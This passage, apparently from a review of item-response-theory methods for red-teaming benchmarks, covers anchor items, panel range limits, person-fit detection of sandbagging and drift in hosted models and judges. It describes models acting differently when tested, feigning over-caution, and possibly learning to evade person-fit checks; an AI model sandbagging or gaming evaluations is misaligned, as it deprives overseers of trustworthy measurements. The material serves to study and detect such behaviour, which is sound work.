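Holding the anchors fixed had almost no downside compared with recalibrating everything. It kept old and new ability estimates comparable, and the work of adding a dataset stayed constant as the suite grew. With enough questions, a random selection ranked models nearly as well as the anchors did, so the main benefit of anchors is a scale that stays comparable over time.

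Habba and colleagues also found that anchors chosen only for their high discrimination gave much larger errors, because they came from a narrow part of the range. On the six datasets, the method needed about 100 reference models to be reliable, although 25 were enough for MMLU.

Habba and colleagues added existing datasets in random order to imitate growth over time. Their experiment showed that a scale can grow, but its important limit for red-teaming is that it did not show whether anchors keep their difficulty while developers train against them.

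### Models beyond the panel's range

Even if no item has leaked, a bank measures a model poorly when few of its items are close to the model's level. Wang and colleagues tested this with five models from families outside their panel. They held the items' difficulties fixed and compared estimates from a short adaptive test with estimates from the full bank.

For refusing harmful requests, the panel's robustness ranged from −0.76 to 1.05. The short test and the full bank differed by an average of 0.13 logits for the two new models inside that range and 0.74 for the three above it. These averages come from very few models. Of the three above the range, Falcon-H1R-7B had a gap of 1.31, and the other two averaged 0.45.

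A model's distance outside the range seems to matter more than whether it is outside. On constrained instructions, Falcon was only 0.4 logits above the panel, and its gap was about 0.1, smaller than the average of 0.24 for models inside the range.

In six of the seven cases where a model fell outside the range, Wang and colleagues then used their boundary search to write about 50 new items for that model. They gave these items to the panel, estimated the items' difficulties while holding the panel's robustness fixed, and estimated the new model's robustness again.

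| Category | Model | Short test / full bank, before | Short test / full bank, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Falcon-H1R-7B | 4.91 / 3.60 | 3.12 / 3.28 |
| Harmful requests | phi-4 | 2.76 / 2.19 | 2.80 / 2.26 |
| Harmful requests | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 2.11 / 1.78 | 2.01 / 1.79 |
| Over-refusal | Falcon-H1R-7B | −1.81 / −2.20 | −2.34 / −2.22 |
| Constrained instructions | Falcon-H1R-7B | 1.28 / 1.38 | 1.99 / 1.76 |
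| Resisting user pushback | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 1.78 / 3.13 | 2.35 / 2.96 |

On harmful requests, the average gap fell from 0.74 to 0.31, almost entirely because of Falcon. The gap shrank in five of the six cases and grew for constrained instructions.

Smaller gaps are weaker evidence than they seem, because both estimates in the last column use the same new items. Sharing those items brings the estimates closer together even if the items' recorded difficulties are wrong. On constrained instructions, the new items raised Falcon's two estimates by 0.7 and 0.4 logits, and the data don't show whether the old or the new values are more accurate.

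The panel limits the accuracy of the new difficulties. Under the Rasch model, the panel's most robust member would resist an attack of difficulty 3.3 in only about 10% of attempts, or four in 40, and the weaker members would resist it even less often. Adding stronger models to the panel would give better estimates, so a developer whose models improve quickly will have to renew the panel as well as the items.

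### Models that behave differently when tested

Reusing items also relies on the model responding to a test as it would to a real user. Leaked items could make sandbagging easier, since a familiar prompt is a clue that the model is being tested.

Person-fit statistics flag response patterns that are improbable for a model's estimated robustness. Suppose a test has 20 easy attacks (difficulty −2) and 20 hard ones (difficulty 2), all with a discrimination of 1. Two models each resist 20 attacks, so both have an estimated robustness of 0. The first resists 18 easy attacks and two hard ones, close to what the formula predicts, and its value on the person-fit statistic l_z is 0.4. The second resists 15 easy attacks and five hard ones, and its l_z is −2.6. A model could produce this second pattern if its developer had trained it on some of the hard attacks.

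Fonseca Rivera and colleagues set their threshold at −0.87 because 10% of 171 genuine models scored below it. If l_z followed a standard normal distribution, the 10% point would be −1.28, which would have caught fewer cases.

This threshold gave the detection rates reported earlier, which were 90% and 97% when the model was cautious selectively and 35% when it was cautious everywhere. The 35% rate depended heavily on the wording of the system prompt. Detection was 18% to 20% with two wordings and 70% with a third that offered an incentive. General caution raised the estimated robustness by a median of 1.69 logits, compared with 0.24 to 0.35 for selective caution. The large shift from general caution explains why adding a comparison with past estimates brought detection to between 94% and 97% for every kind of run.

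That comparison works only if the past estimate reflects the model's normal behavior. If a model has been over-cautious in every test since its release, the old and new estimates will agree and the comparison won't reveal the over-caution. A real improvement in safety also raises the estimate, so a large shift is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove sandbagging. Running two checks can push the overall false-alarm rate above 10%.

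Fonseca Rivera and colleagues didn't test models trained to evade detection. Such a model could learn to fail a plausible number of hard attacks, so that its person-fit statistics would look normal.

### When stored results no longer describe the model

A company can change the model behind a hosted service without changing the service's name. This probably happened with the endpoint whose TruthfulQA results differed on 33.6% of items after two months. That conclusion depends on 2.0% being the right baseline for ordinary variation at this endpoint, because repeated results from the typical endpoint differed on 25% of items.

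A stored result therefore describes a service on a particular date. Before comparing it with a new model's result, testers should rerun some of the old items on the same service. If many results have changed, they need to retest the service in full. The old responses are still valid evidence of the items' difficulties if one unchanged model produced them. But testers can't assume the old robustness estimate still applies when they use that service to calibrate new items. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by using open-weight models, which anyone who saves the files can run again years later.

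Results for one generation of a model are also a poor guide to the next. *The Moving Target* (2026) made 40 comparisons between neighbouring generations of open-source chat models on trustworthiness tests. Scores changed by an average of 8.0 percentage points, compared with about 2.2 expected by chance under a simple statistical model, and nearly half the changes were declines.

Judges can change even when the model does not. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) tracked people's votes on pairs of answers from models that had not changed. The share of votes that rated both answers as bad rose for 17 of 18 models, and the average rise was 1.40 percentage points a month. After the researchers subtracted the trend in votes on other unchanged models, the average rise fell to 0.19 points a month.

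The same method would work for a bank of attacks. Testers could run a few saved open-weight models alongside each new one and have the current judge score all the replies. If the saved models' scores shift together, the judge has probably changed, and testers can correct the new model's score before comparing it with older results.
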